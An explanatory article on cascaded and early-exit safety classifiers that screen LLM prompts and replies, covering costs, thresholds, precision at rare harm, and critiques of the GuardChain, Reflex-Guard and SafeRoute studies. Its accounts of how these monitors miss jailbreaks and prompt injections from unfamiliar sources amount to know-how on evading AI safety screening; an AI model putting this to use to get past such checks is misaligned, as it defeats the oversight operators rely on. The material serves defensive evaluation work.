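# Early-exit and cascaded classifiers for fast safety screening of LLM traffic

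## How staged safety screening works and how it is measured

Companies that serve large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, check the traffic for dangerous content, such as a request for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, or a reply that gives such help. Developers also train the models to refuse, but in the Google DeepMind study *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge that current training is not robust enough on its own. So companies usually check traffic with a separate guard model, which is trained to judge whether a prompt or reply is harmful. The model that answers the user is called the guarded model.

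Running a strong guard model on every request is slow and expensive. Staged screening lowers the cost by first sending all traffic through a cheaper classifier, which clears most requests, and running the strong model only on the rest. This reduces accuracy because the cheaper classifier also clears some harmful requests. Most of the terms defined below are ways of counting those misses.

### What a check reads and what it costs

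A check can read the prompt before the guarded model starts, the reply during or after writing, or both together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, uses the term "exchange classifier" for a guard that first evaluates the prompt alone, then evaluates the reply in light of the prompt, one batch of tokens (word fragments) at a time. For agents, checks can also cover tool calls. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra, the company now monitors all tool-using traffic in the model's external deployment for misaligned behavior, "with significant compute cost".

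A guard model's errors and the delay it adds both depend on whether it reads only the prompt or also the reply. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey that ran nine guardrails on the same data, tested the open guard model WildGuard on benign prompts that sound harmful. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of them when it read only the prompt, and fewer than 5% when it also read the reply. But a check on a finished reply cannot begin until the reply has been generated. The survey measures extra delay as the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it, and for the same guard model, checking the reply always added more delay than checking the prompt. Some prompt checks even had a negative extra delay on harmful prompts, because the guarded model does not generate a reply to a blocked prompt.

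Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every interaction with a comparably capable language model could double the cost of serving it. The overhead in deployed systems has been smaller but still substantial. Anthropic's first classifiers added 23% to computation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches, even though smaller classifiers select what the reasoning model reviews.

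The delay per check looks small by comparison. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) timed models of typical guard size on an NVIDIA B300, a current data-center processor. A model with 1.7 billion parameters took 26.8 milliseconds to produce a 14-token verdict, and one with 4 billion took 39.0 milliseconds. Four checks on one long answer took the smaller model 107 milliseconds. Manohararajah and Thangarasa are designing a rival chip and benefit if the B300 looks slow. However, their figures leave out the time spent reading the text, so the real wait is longer.

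### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers produce a score, a number that rises with the apparent danger of the text. The simplest is the linear probe:

s = w·z + b

Here z is a list of numbers that describes the text, w is a list of weights fitted to labeled examples, and b is a constant. The classifier multiplies each number by its weight, then adds the results and b to get the score s. A standard function can convert s to a value between 0 and 1 that can be read as a probability. If z comes from the guarded model's internal activations, which are intermediate values the model computes anyway, the classifier is called an activation probe and takes very little extra computation.

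The threshold is the score at which the classifier's decision changes, for example from clearing a request to escalating it. The false-positive rate is the share of benign requests that the classifier flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful requests that it misses. Recall is one minus the false-negative rate. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also raises the false-positive rate.

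Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are harmful. It matters to users whose requests are blocked because it measures how often a block is correct. Unlike the two error rates, it depends on how common harmful requests are. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and it is low whenever either one is low. Guard models are often ranked by F1, but the score depends on the test set as much as on the model. Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured an F1 of 89.2 for the open guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B on one widely used set of prompts, but 69.6 on a set of replies.

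AUROC avoids the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random benign one: 0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ordering. Since it depends only on the order of the scores, it carries no information about calibration, the agreement between a classifier's stated probabilities and how often it is right. If a classifier is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the requests that it scores at 0.9 are harmful. Staged designs lean on this property, because a rule such as "stop if the classifier is 99% sure" is only as good as the 99%. (Engineers also speak of calibrating a threshold, by which they mean choosing it so that the classifier flags, say, 1% of a benign sample. A badly calibrated classifier can still have a well-chosen threshold.)

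### Cascades, early exits and ensembles

The staged design is older than language models. In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) built a face detector that checked every small window of an image, though almost none contained a face. The first classifier used two features, each measuring the difference in brightness between neighboring rectangles, and ran in about 60 processor instructions. Its threshold was set low enough to pass every face in a validation set, along with 40% of the windows without a face. Only windows that passed went on to the next, slightly larger classifier, and the full cascade had 38 stages and more than 6,000 features. On a test set with 507 faces among 75 million windows, the detector computed an average of 10 features per window. Viola and Jones cite an earlier detector by Rowley and colleagues, in which a fast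 network selected candidates for a slower one.

The longer journal version, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004), tested directly whether staging reduces accuracy by comparing a cascade of ten 20-feature stages with a single 200-feature classifier. Accuracy hardly differed, and the cascade was almost ten times faster. The design carries over to safety screening because positives are similarly rare there. Unlike faces, however, people who want harmful answers adapt to a detector, and Kramár and colleagues found that their own techniques did little to stop attackers who do so.

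A cascade is a sequence of classifiers, each needing more compute than the last, in which each one classifies some requests and passes the rest to the next. In the common two-stage version, the first stage runs on all traffic and the second runs only on the requests that the first escalates. The escalation rate, e, is the share of all requests escalated to the second stage.

Early exit applies the same idea inside one classifier, which stops computing once its partial result is confident enough. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* considers a version in which one large classifier adds up its features and stops if the running sum falls too low. The drawback, according to the paper, is that a single large classifier could feasibly train on perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 negative examples, while the last stages of a cascade train on the hardest few thousand out of hundreds of millions. In a neural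 network, early exit has the advantage that a request that does not stop early continues from the layers already computed, whereas the second stage of a cascade usually starts again from the raw text.

An ensemble combines the scores of several classifiers into one decision, for instance by averaging them. It improves accuracy, provided that the classifiers make different mistakes. If all of them run on every request, the total compute is the sum of what each one uses, so an ensemble saves no compute by itself. It is therefore more practical in the second stage of a cascade, which receives little traffic.

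### Which requests leave early

Under one of the two exit rules in use, the first stage clears low-scoring inputs as safe and escalates everything else, so it cannot block anything itself. Cunningham and colleagues chose this rule for Anthropic's cascade because a false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal. The first stage can therefore be a weak classifier that uses little compute and flags liberally.

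Under the other rule both confident ends leave. Kramár and colleagues define it with two thresholds on the probe's score, τ1 and τ2:

- score at or below τ1: clear the request
- score between τ1 and τ2: let a language model decide
- score at or above τ2: flag the request

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) uses the same scheme in a three-stage pipeline, in which each stage returns allow, block or escalate. This scheme saves more computation, but later stages cannot correct an earlier stage that confidently allows harmful traffic or blocks safe traffic.

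A wider middle band increases a cascade's compute because more prompts go to the larger model. The cascade in *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a classifier of 147 million parameters with one of 8 billion. Raising the threshold for settling a case at the first stage from 0.95 to 0.99 increased the share of prompts sent to the larger model from 43% to 62% on a multilingual benchmark, and raised the cascade's two reported quality scores by 3.7 and 5.2 points. These escalation rates are high enough to limit the savings. At 43%, a cascade can save at most 57% of the larger model's compute, even if its first stage uses almost none.

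### Cost, delay and the ceiling on recall

Let C1 and C2 be the cost of running each stage on one request, and T1 and T2 the time each takes. Then, on average over all requests,

cost = C1 + e·C2

mean latency = T1 + e·T2

Escalated requests run through both stages, so a cascade uses less compute than running the second stage on every request only if C1/C2 is less than 1 − e. If the first stage escalates most of its traffic, the cascade can use more compute than the second stage alone.

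Anthropic's figures are consistent with the formula for total compute. In an earlier two-stage version of the company's system, Cunningham and colleagues used a first stage that needed about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. In units of C2, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, which is the share they report. At these values, halving the escalation rate saves little, so reducing total compute substantially requires a first stage that uses less.

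Latency varies widely between requests, which the mean does not show. Suppose that the first stage takes 1 millisecond, the second takes the 39 milliseconds measured for the 4-billion-parameter model, and 5% of requests go on to the second stage. The mean is about 3 milliseconds, but 95% of requests take 1 millisecond and the rest take 40. Starting both stages at once would save the escalated requests 1 millisecond, but every request would then use C1 + C2, so the cascade would no longer save compute.

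Recall obeys a product rule. When only low scores leave, the system catches a harmful request only if the first stage escalates it and the second stage then flags it, so

system recall = first-stage recall × second-stage recall on escalated requests

The second factor is at most 1, so system recall cannot exceed first-stage recall. Even a perfect second stage cannot catch a harmful request that never reaches it. Losses compound over many stages. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* gives the example of ten stages that each keep 99% of faces and together keep about 90%. If the first stage also blocks high-scoring requests outright, the limit on recall stays the same, because the system still misses harmful requests below the lower threshold. The system's false-positive rate is then at least the share of benign requests that score above the upper threshold, because the first stage blocks those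 without sending them to the second.

When only low-scoring requests exit early, the stages' false-positive rates also multiply, which lowers the overall rate. If the first stage escalates 5% of benign requests and the second flags 1% of those, the system blocks 0.05%. The 1% must be measured on escalated requests, which the first stage has already scored as suspicious. Viola and Jones observed that later stages face harder examples and so have higher false-positive rates at the same recall. A rate measured on ordinary traffic would therefore understate how many benign requests the cascade blocks.

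### A worked example with rare harm

A hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 200 are harmful. The first stage catches 98% of the harmful requests and escalates 5% of the benign ones. Of the requests that reach it, the second stage catches 95% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the benign ones.

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 200 | 999,800 |
| Escalated to the second stage | 196 | 49,990 |
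| Blocked by the second stage | 186 | 500 |

About 50,200 requests are escalated, an escalation rate of 5%. The system catches 186 harmful requests, a recall of 93%, and blocks 500 benign ones. Its precision is 186/686, or 27%, so nearly three in four blocked requests are harmless. If the first stage uses 1% as much compute per request as the second, the total is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, or about 6% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. Second-stage checks account for five sixths of that total, and almost all of them are on benign requests because harmful ones are so rare. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* makes the same point about faces, noting that when positives are extremely rare, the share of cases a stage passes on is in effect its false-positive rate.

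The example also gives a reason to be wary of the upper exit, where the first stage blocks high-scoring requests outright. If 0.1% of benign requests, about 1,000, score high enough to be blocked there, false blocks at least double. The upper exit avoids at most 1,200 of the 50,200 second checks, even if it also blocks all 196 harmful requests. When harm is rare, nearly all of the avoided second checks come from requests that the first stage clears as safe.

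Precision follows from recall r, false-positive rate f and prevalence π, the share of requests that are harmful:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Holding both classifiers fixed and changing only the prevalence gives the following.

| Harmful requests per million | Precision | Cost relative to second stage on everything |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.6% | 6% |
| 200 | 27% | 6% |
| 2,000 | 79% | 6% |
| 80,000 | 99% | 13% |

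The last row corresponds to a published estimate that roughly 8% of real-world queries are malicious. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting harmful model behavior, cites earlier work for this figure and reports precision at that rate to guard against the base-rate fallacy, which is judging a detector by its error rates while ignoring how rare its target is. The rate for a single kind of danger is probably far lower. OpenAI estimated in October 2025, in a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained indicators of suicidal thoughts. Such messages are not harmful requests in the sense used here, but the estimate shows how rare one sensitive category can be in ordinary traffic.

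Measured detectors behave as the formula predicts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines classifiers that look for signs that an outsider has taken control of an agent. Despite an AUROC of 0.879, one detector had a precision of only 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one, when 2% of cases were attacks and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its computed precision was 0.004. A second detector had a higher AUROC, 0.936, and a precision of 0.238 at the 2% rate, but its threshold, also chosen for 80% recall, caught only 68% of attacks in the test data.

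Measured performance also depends on the kind of benign traffic. For the detector with the AUROC of 0.879, precision at the 2% rate was 0.117 when all the negatives were plainly benign and 0.039 when all were hard cases. Similarly, in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of benign prompts from one public collection of chatbot conversations flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of those from another. A vendor's false-positive rate therefore describes the vendor's sample and may not hold for other traffic. In the worked example, a rise from 1% to 3.6% at the second stage would increase the number of wrongly blocked requests from 500 to 1,800.

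Rare harm is also hard to measure. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly at such low prevalence. A random sample of 10,000 requests from the invented service would contain about two harmful ones, far too few to estimate recall. Evaluators can instead measure recall on a collection of known harmful requests and the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, then compute precision from an assumed prevalence. The computed precision depends on that assumption. If harm is ten times rarer than supposed, the 27% precision in the example is really 3.6%.

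## Word-frequency classifiers ahead of a neural model

A classifier that works from word counts can screen a prompt in a few milliseconds on a CPU, without the GPU that neural guard models usually need. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi and colleagues describe GuardChain, which puts such a classifier ahead of a small neural model to detect jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model break its safety rules. The word-based classifiers were about as accurate as the neural ones on attacks from familiar sources, but they missed most attacks from other sources, usually scoring them too low for the cascade to escalate them to the neural model.

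### Turning words into a score

The word-based classifiers read a list of TF-IDF values, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. A term has a high value if it occurs often in the prompt at hand but in few other prompts. In the basic version,

tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log(N / df(t))

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times term t occurs in prompt d, N is the number of training prompts, and df(t) is the number of those prompts that contain t. With 10,000 training prompts, a word that occurs in all of them has the value log(1) = 0, and one that occurs in only ten has a value of about 6.9 per occurrence. Terms can be single words, short sequences of words or short sequences of characters.

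Word-frequency classifiers discard most of the word order in a prompt. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses TF-IDF as a baseline and predicts that it will pick up overt attack wording, such as repeated jailbreak phrases, but not context or the structure of an instruction. Training also fixes the vocabulary, so words that were not in the training prompts don't affect the score.

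Majhi and colleagues compared three kinds of classifier on these values. The simplest is a linear support vector machine (SVM). It computes the same weighted sum as the linear probe, s = w·z + b, and training looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between attacks and benign prompts. It does so by minimizing

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢsᵢ)

where yᵢ is +1 for an attack and −1 for a benign prompt. The first term favors a wide gap, the second penalizes training prompts that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side, and C sets the balance between them.

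The other two kinds are ensembles of decision trees. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the value for a certain word exceeds 2, and assigns a score at the end of each path. It can therefore learn that a word is suspicious only alongside another, which a weighted sum of single words cannot do. A random forest trains each tree independently on a random sample of the training prompts and averages the trees' results. The one in this study had 300 trees.

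LightGBM, a widely used program for gradient boosting, grows trees in sequence instead, so that each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The new tree f minimizes

Σ [gᵢ f(xᵢ) + ½ hᵢ f(xᵢ)²] + Ω(f)

where gᵢ and hᵢ are the slope and curvature of the error on prompt i at the current prediction, and Ω(f) penalizes complicated trees. For a prompt that the ensemble already scores correctly the slope is close to zero, so the new tree mostly fits the prompts that are still wrong. Majhi and colleagues allowed up to 2,000 trees and stopped when 50 more brought no improvement.

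### GuardChain's three stages

A pattern filter comes first. In under a millisecond it searches the prompt for fixed expressions typical of attacks. The remaining prompts go to a CPU classifier, LightGBM in the main version, whose score s lies between 0 and 1:

- s above 0.65: block the prompt
- s below 0.35: allow it
- s within 0.15 of 0.5: escalate it to the neural model

An earlier pipeline with a TF-IDF classifier, described in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025), has no early exit for benign prompts. Each input stage either blocks a prompt or passes it on, so a benign prompt goes through every stage. Rao and colleagues timed their defenses only on attacks, which are the prompts most likely to exit early.

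The neural model is Mamba-130M, a network with about 130 million parameters. It reads a prompt one token at a time and updates an internal state h:

hₖ = A·hₖ₋₁ + Bₖ·xₖ

Here xₖ is the current token, and hₖ₋₁ is the state left by all earlier tokens. The network computes Bₖ from the current token, so it can store some tokens and nearly ignore others. Computation grows in proportion to prompt length. It grows faster in a transformer, the design behind most language models, because attention compares every pair of tokens.

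Majhi and colleagues trained Mamba in two phases, first on about 500,000 examples of hate speech, toxic language and personal information, then on about 510,000 jailbreak and disguised prompts. The second phase raised F1 on jailbreaks from 0.032 to 0.960 but lowered it on toxic language from 0.628 to 0.301. The resulting model is specialized for jailbreaks and could not replace a general guard model.

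### Three tests and their results

Majhi and colleagues merged nine public collections into 43,523 distinct prompts. For the first test, they split the prompts at random, so the training and test data came from the same sources. This gave 5,924 test prompts, 53% of them attacks. For the second, they split the prompts by source, with four collections for training and five for testing. This test has 3,196 attacks and only 100 benign prompts. The third test also has 5,924 prompts, but with characters altered to disguise the words.

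A random train-test split can make a classifier look more accurate than it is. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests detectors on 17 datasets, holding out one at a time. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so under a random split a classifier can get many answers right just by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from.

The table gives F1 on each test. Gemma-2B is a small open language model from Google that Majhi and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. The times are for familiar prompts processed one at a time.

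| Classifier | Familiar sources | Unseen sources | Disguised text | Time per prompt | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM (words) | 0.964 | 0.424 | 0.910 | 3.4 ms | $0.17 |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.948 | 49.4 ms | $2.77 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 | 24.3 ms | $6.80 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.687 | 48.5 ms | $13.54 |
| Full cascade | 0.911 | 0.573 | 0.942 | 32.8 ms | – |
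| Flag everything | 0.697 | 0.985 | 0.697 | – | – |

The single classifiers are about equally accurate on familiar sources, so the choice between them depends on cost and speed. The costs are rough estimates because Majhi and colleagues multiplied each measured time by Amazon's hourly price for a suitable server but ran the timings on other hardware. For example, they timed LightGBM on a 32-core machine but used the price of a server with four virtual cores.

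Only 23% of the mistakes that the SVM and Mamba made on familiar prompts overlapped. This was a reason to combine the models, since each could in principle correct many of the other's mistakes. However, a cascade corrects an earlier classifier's mistake only if that classifier had low confidence in its prediction.

### Why the cascade lost accuracy on familiar prompts

Majhi and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that on familiar data the CPU stage resolves 80% of traffic "at near-peak F1". The full cascade scored 0.911, against 0.968 for LightGBM alone and 0.960 for Mamba alone. It was also slower than Mamba, at 32.8 milliseconds against 24.3. Its only advantage over Mamba is its lower cost, about $2.40 per million prompts by the formula C1 + e·C2, allowing for the prompts that the filter stops.

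The speed result follows from the choice of LightGBM, which takes twice as long as Mamba, so a cascade that runs it on most prompts cannot be faster than Mamba alone. The SVM would be a better first stage. With an escalation band of the same width, it sent fewer than 8% of familiar prompts to Mamba. At 8%, the cascade would average about 5 milliseconds and $0.71 per million, and the SVM's own F1 is only 0.004 below LightGBM's.

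The loss of accuracy comes almost entirely from the pattern filter. According to an appendix, the filter settled 1,051 of the 5,924 familiar prompts (18%). LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.968 to 0.909 with the filter in front of it, and adding Mamba raised it to just 0.911 because only 1.9% of prompts reached Mamba. Another appendix reports a version that pairs LightGBM directly with Mamba, apparently without the filter and with a margin of 0.10. It scored 0.971, higher than either model alone in the main comparison.

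Majhi and colleagues did not record how many of the filter's decisions were wrong, but their other counts allow an estimate. LightGBM alone wrongly flagged 68 of the 2,756 benign prompts and missed 131 attacks. If the filter only blocks, and LightGBM treats the remaining prompts as before, an F1 of 0.909 means the filter wrongly blocked roughly 400 to 570 more benign prompts, or 15% to 21% of all benign prompts in the test. LightGBM and Mamba could not correct these errors because they never received the blocked prompts.

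The filter probably did not save much time either. Majhi and colleagues credit it with making LightGBM 1.5 times faster on familiar prompts. But on the unseen-source test, the average time fell from 49.4 to 37.4 milliseconds even though the filter stopped only one of 3,296 prompts. A difference in how they took the two measurements more likely explains the speedup.

### Confident errors on unseen sources

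LightGBM caught 26% of the attacks from unseen sources, and the random forest caught 6%. An attack in unfamiliar wording contains few of the terms that training linked to attacks. Most of its other words also appear in benign prompts, so its score is low rather than near the middle. The cascade then clears the prompt as safe, although the low score means only that the classifier found none of the warning signs learned in training.

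Other work confirms how much these classifiers depend on particular words. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), the AUROC of a TF-IDF classifier for jailbreaks fell from 0.982 to 0.828 when the data changed. Every jailbreak in the original test set contained at least one of 50 telltale words. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so changing the threshold could not have recovered the loss. Neural detectors also make confident errors. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) found that three of them missed unfamiliar attacks with near-total confidence, even where a standard measure of calibration looked good.

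By Majhi and colleagues' own counts, at most 1,910 of the 3,196 attacks from unseen sources (60%) can have escaped because their benign scores were too confident for escalation. The paper reports 2,307 (72.2%), but that is how many attacks the filter and LightGBM miss with no neural stage behind them. With Mamba added, the cascade catches 397 of these, so LightGBM must have escalated them.

The cascade still missed most attacks because they were never escalated to Mamba. Escalating 20.3% of prompts raised recall from 28% to 40% and F1 from 0.435 to 0.573, while Mamba alone had a recall of 97.5% and an F1 of 0.981.

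Widening the escalation band helps somewhat. Increasing the margin around 0.5 from 0.05 to 0.15 raised F1 on unseen sources from 0.478 to 0.573 and the average time from 39.4 to 42.9 milliseconds. F1 on the other two tests changed by at most 0.002. A wider band still can't escalate attacks with scores near zero unless it sends nearly everything to Mamba, in which case the cascade no longer saves time.

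A fixed margin can also escalate far too many prompts. On the toxic-language task, LightGBM's best threshold was 0.15 rather than 0.5, and a margin of 0.15 around it covered every score from 0 to 0.30, so the cascade sent 99.5% of that task's prompts to Mamba. Majhi and colleagues suggest setting the margin separately for each task or training a small router to decide what to escalate.

The cost saving on unseen sources is smaller than reported. The reported estimate is $3.58 per million prompts for the cascade, against $6.80 for Mamba alone, but the cascade figure omits the cost of running LightGBM on prompts that are then escalated to Mamba. Including it raises the cascade's cost to about $4.15.

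### How far to trust the comparison

The unseen-source test is 97% malicious, so F1 is a poor measure of performance on it. A rule that flags every prompt scores 0.985, slightly more than Mamba. PromptGuard, a guard model from Meta, scored 0.984 even though it flagged all 100 benign prompts. Mamba did distinguish between the two classes, but it flagged 42 of the benign prompts and the cascade flagged 7, a difference that the gap in their F1 scores doesn't show. With so few benign prompts, all from one collection, neither rate is a reliable estimate for ordinary traffic, but a false-positive rate near 42% would make a filter unusable.

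The models may also have had different training data. Majhi and colleagues scored a single trained version of Mamba on all three tests, but they refitted the word-based classifiers on the four training collections for the unseen-source test. If Mamba's jailbreak examples came from the mixed data, the "unseen" sources were not new to it, which could account for much of its lead. Gemma-2B scored 0.795 on this test in the main comparison and 0.997 after training on the mixed data. Even LightGBM scored 0.991 in the appendix on learned routing, presumably because that version was also trained on the mixed data.

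A similar problem affects the results on disguised text, where LightGBM appears to beat Gemma-2B by 26 points. Mamba's second training phase included disguised prompts, while Gemma-2B apparently trained only on ordinary ones. According to the stated procedure, LightGBM did too. However, Majhi and colleagues list a separate threshold for LightGBM on disguised text, and two appendices give its F1 on that test as 0.346 instead of 0.948. Most likely, the higher score comes from a version trained on disguised text and the lower one from a version that wasn't. If so, the word-count model's lead over Gemma-2B may be due only to its training data.

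The lower figure also shows that making up for a poor first classifier requires escalating many more prompts. LightGBM followed by Mamba, with a margin of 0.05, had an F1 of 0.346 and escalated 3.6% of disguised prompts. Raising the margin to 0.35 increased F1 to 0.645, but the cascade escalated 34.4% of prompts.

Errors on benign text need a separate test, because unfamiliar benign prompts can contain words that a classifier associates with attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studied detectors of prompt injection, in which input text tries to override a model's instructions. A TF-IDF classifier wrongly flagged 25.2% of benign legal text, although its recall was unchanged. On benign prompts about security topics from public collections, its false-positive rate was at least 24% at every threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above.

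The SVM of Rao and colleagues shows the same weakness on less specialized text. They report a specificity of 96.5%, but they count benign prompts as the positive class, so this is the share of attacks that the SVM blocked. It also blocked 13% of benign prompts. A first stage with that error rate on benign prompts should escalate the prompts it suspects rather than block them.

### Sentence embeddings as a first stage

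A sentence encoder can keep the first stage small without making it depend on exact words. It is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. An unfamiliar word can therefore affect the score because it resembles familiar ones. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, used an encoder with 33 million parameters that produces 384 numbers per prompt, and trained seven light classifiers on them. The best, another program for gradient-boosted trees, had an F1 of 0.955 and a recall of 95.9%.

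The encoder accounts for most of the delay. On an older data-center GPU it took 35.3 milliseconds, and LightGBM, the fastest of the seven classifiers, added 2.3. Ahmed and colleagues report 95.9% recall at 37.6 milliseconds, but this combines the best classifier's recall with LightGBM's time. Whole requests averaged 69.8 milliseconds with the best classifier and 54.9 with LightGBM, and the slowest 1% took more than 280 milliseconds with either.

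Ahmed and colleagues recommend sending prompts with scores near the threshold to a person or a slower language model, but they did not test this. Their results suggest that this approach would miss some of the same cases as GuardChain. At the default threshold of 0.25, Reflex-Guard missed all 60 examples of one type of attack, whose scores averaged 0.05. A prompt with that score would have been cleared even if every prompt within 0.15 of the threshold had been sent for further review.

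Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60, and Ahmed and colleagues report no false positives among 2,000 benign prompts, the highest of which scored 0.027. This does not fit their main results, in which the same classifier had a precision of 95.2% at a threshold of 0.25, meaning that some benign prompts scored above 0.25. The number of false positives at 0.03 therefore remains uncertain.

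## Learning which requests need the larger guard model

GuardChain's fixed escalation band misses attacks that the first classifier confidently scores as benign. An alternative is to train a router, a small extra classifier that predicts which requests the larger model would judge better. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) built one for two of Meta's open guard models, Llama-Guard-3-1B and Llama-Guard-3-8B, with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The router was faster and usually slightly more accurate than escalating whenever the 1B model was uncertain.

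### What perfect routing would gain

Lee and colleagues first calculated how well the two models would do if a router always chose correctly between them. They used the test set of WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts and replies labeled for harm. The test set has 1,689 items, of which 282 are harmful.

| | F1 | Precision | Recall | Share sent to the 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B model alone | 0.670 | 0.678 | 0.663 | 0% |
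| 8B model alone | 0.709 | 0.825 | 0.621 | 100% |
| Perfect router | 0.815 | 0.905 | 0.741 | 5.27% |

The perfect router beats the 8B model because the 1B and 8B models make different mistakes. The precision and recall figures imply that the 1B model misclassifies 184 items and the 8B model 144. The 8B model correctly classifies 89 of the 184, and these are the 5.27% that the perfect router escalates. Running the 8B model on everything corrects those 89 errors but adds 49 on items the 1B model gets right, while the perfect router adds none. Of the 89 corrections, 67 remove false alarms. The 8B model misses more harmful items than the 1B model, with a recall of 62% against 66%.

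The 0.815 is not a realistic target, because the perfect router chooses by looking at the true labels. A router that matched it without the labels would make the 8B model unnecessary. The 1B model is wrong on every request that a perfect router escalates, and since there are only two possible verdicts, reversing its verdict would give the right answer without running the 8B model. Even a coin toss in place of the 8B model would score about 0.84 under perfect routing, because it would be right on about half of the 184 errors. The comparison shows that the two models' errors differ, but not how much of the difference a real router can predict.

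### Training the router

Each training example x gets a label t from running both guard models on it:

- t = 1 if the small model is wrong and the large model is right
- t = 0 otherwise

Requests are labeled 0 when both models are right, both are wrong, or only the small model is right. Escalating them wastes compute in the first two cases and introduces an error in the third.

The router is a three-layer neural network. It reads the small model's last-layer activations at the final token, which are the numbers that the small model uses for its own verdict. Since the small model runs on every request anyway, the router adds little computation. Its output f(x) lies between 0 and 1, and training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the examples:

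−[t log f(x) + (1 − t) log(1 − f(x))]

Few examples have the label 1, so Lee and colleagues had a language model write seven paraphrases of every example, then ran both guard models on the paraphrases to label them. Removing the paraphrases made routing worse, but one paraphrase per example gave most of the benefit.

In use, the system compares f(x) with a threshold ε. If f(x) is above ε, the large model runs and its verdict replaces the small model's. Otherwise the small model's verdict stands, whether it allows or blocks the request. Lowering ε escalates more requests. The router's output is not a realistic probability, because the training batches contained roughly equal numbers of examples labeled 1 and 0. If only 5% of real requests benefit from the large model, an output of 0.5 from an ideally trained router means about a 5% chance that the large model will help. An operator should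 therefore choose ε by measuring the escalation rate on ordinary traffic.

### The corrected results

Lee and colleagues reran all their experiments for a December 2026 revision, after a reader reported an error in how their code formatted inputs. About 70% of the WildGuardMix training examples are prompts without a reply. When the code processed these together with prompt-reply pairs, it added the word "None" as the reply, and the 1B model then classified that reply instead of the prompt. So the router's training features and labels did not match the inputs it received in testing. The revision also removes a duplicated start marker from the 1B model's input, which had slightly changed its scores.

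The main conclusions held in the corrected version. Lee and colleagues measure routing with a routing F1, which counts requests labeled 1 as positives and escalated requests as predicted positives. SafeRoute's average routing F1 over six test sets rose from 0.496 in the earlier version to 0.505 in the corrected one. Escalating on uncertainty had a higher routing F1 than SafeRoute on OpenAI's moderation benchmark in the earlier version, but SafeRoute now leads on all six test sets.

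The revision changed one secondary finding. Two earlier layers of the 1B model now give a higher routing F1 than the last layer, up to 0.566. But a higher routing F1 does not guarantee a better safety filter. Routers trained on these layers escalated only 11% to 12% of requests, against 19.7% for the last layer, and the whole system's F1 for detecting harm was lower, at 0.733 and 0.738 against 0.755. According to the revision, paraphrases of one example could also end up in both the training and the validation data, though the six test sets are separate.

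### Escalating on entropy

The simplest alternative to a trained router uses the small model's own uncertainty. If q is its probability that a request is harmful, the entropy is

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when q is 0.5. Lee and colleagues escalated requests with an entropy above 0.5, or a q between about 0.11 and 0.89. This rule had a mean routing F1 of 0.346.

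They also tried improving the small model's calibration first. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe" by a constant τ, fitted on labeled data, before converting them to probabilities. A τ above 1 makes an overconfident model less confident. With τ = 2, a q of 0.95 becomes 0.81. After temperature scaling, the mean routing F1 fell to 0.259.

*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, points out that temperature scaling changes every confidence value but keeps their order, so the fall does not mean that calibration damaged the model's judgment of which requests were uncertain. With the entropy threshold fixed at 0.5, lower confidence leads to more escalation, and at τ = 2 the band widens to every q between 0.015 and 0.985. The running times fit this explanation. On HarmBench, which includes jailbreak attacks, the time rose from 29.1 to 45.9 seconds.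 Raising the threshold to match would have restored exactly the original routing. Some of the extra escalations helped, though, since F1 for detecting harm rose slightly on five of the six test sets.

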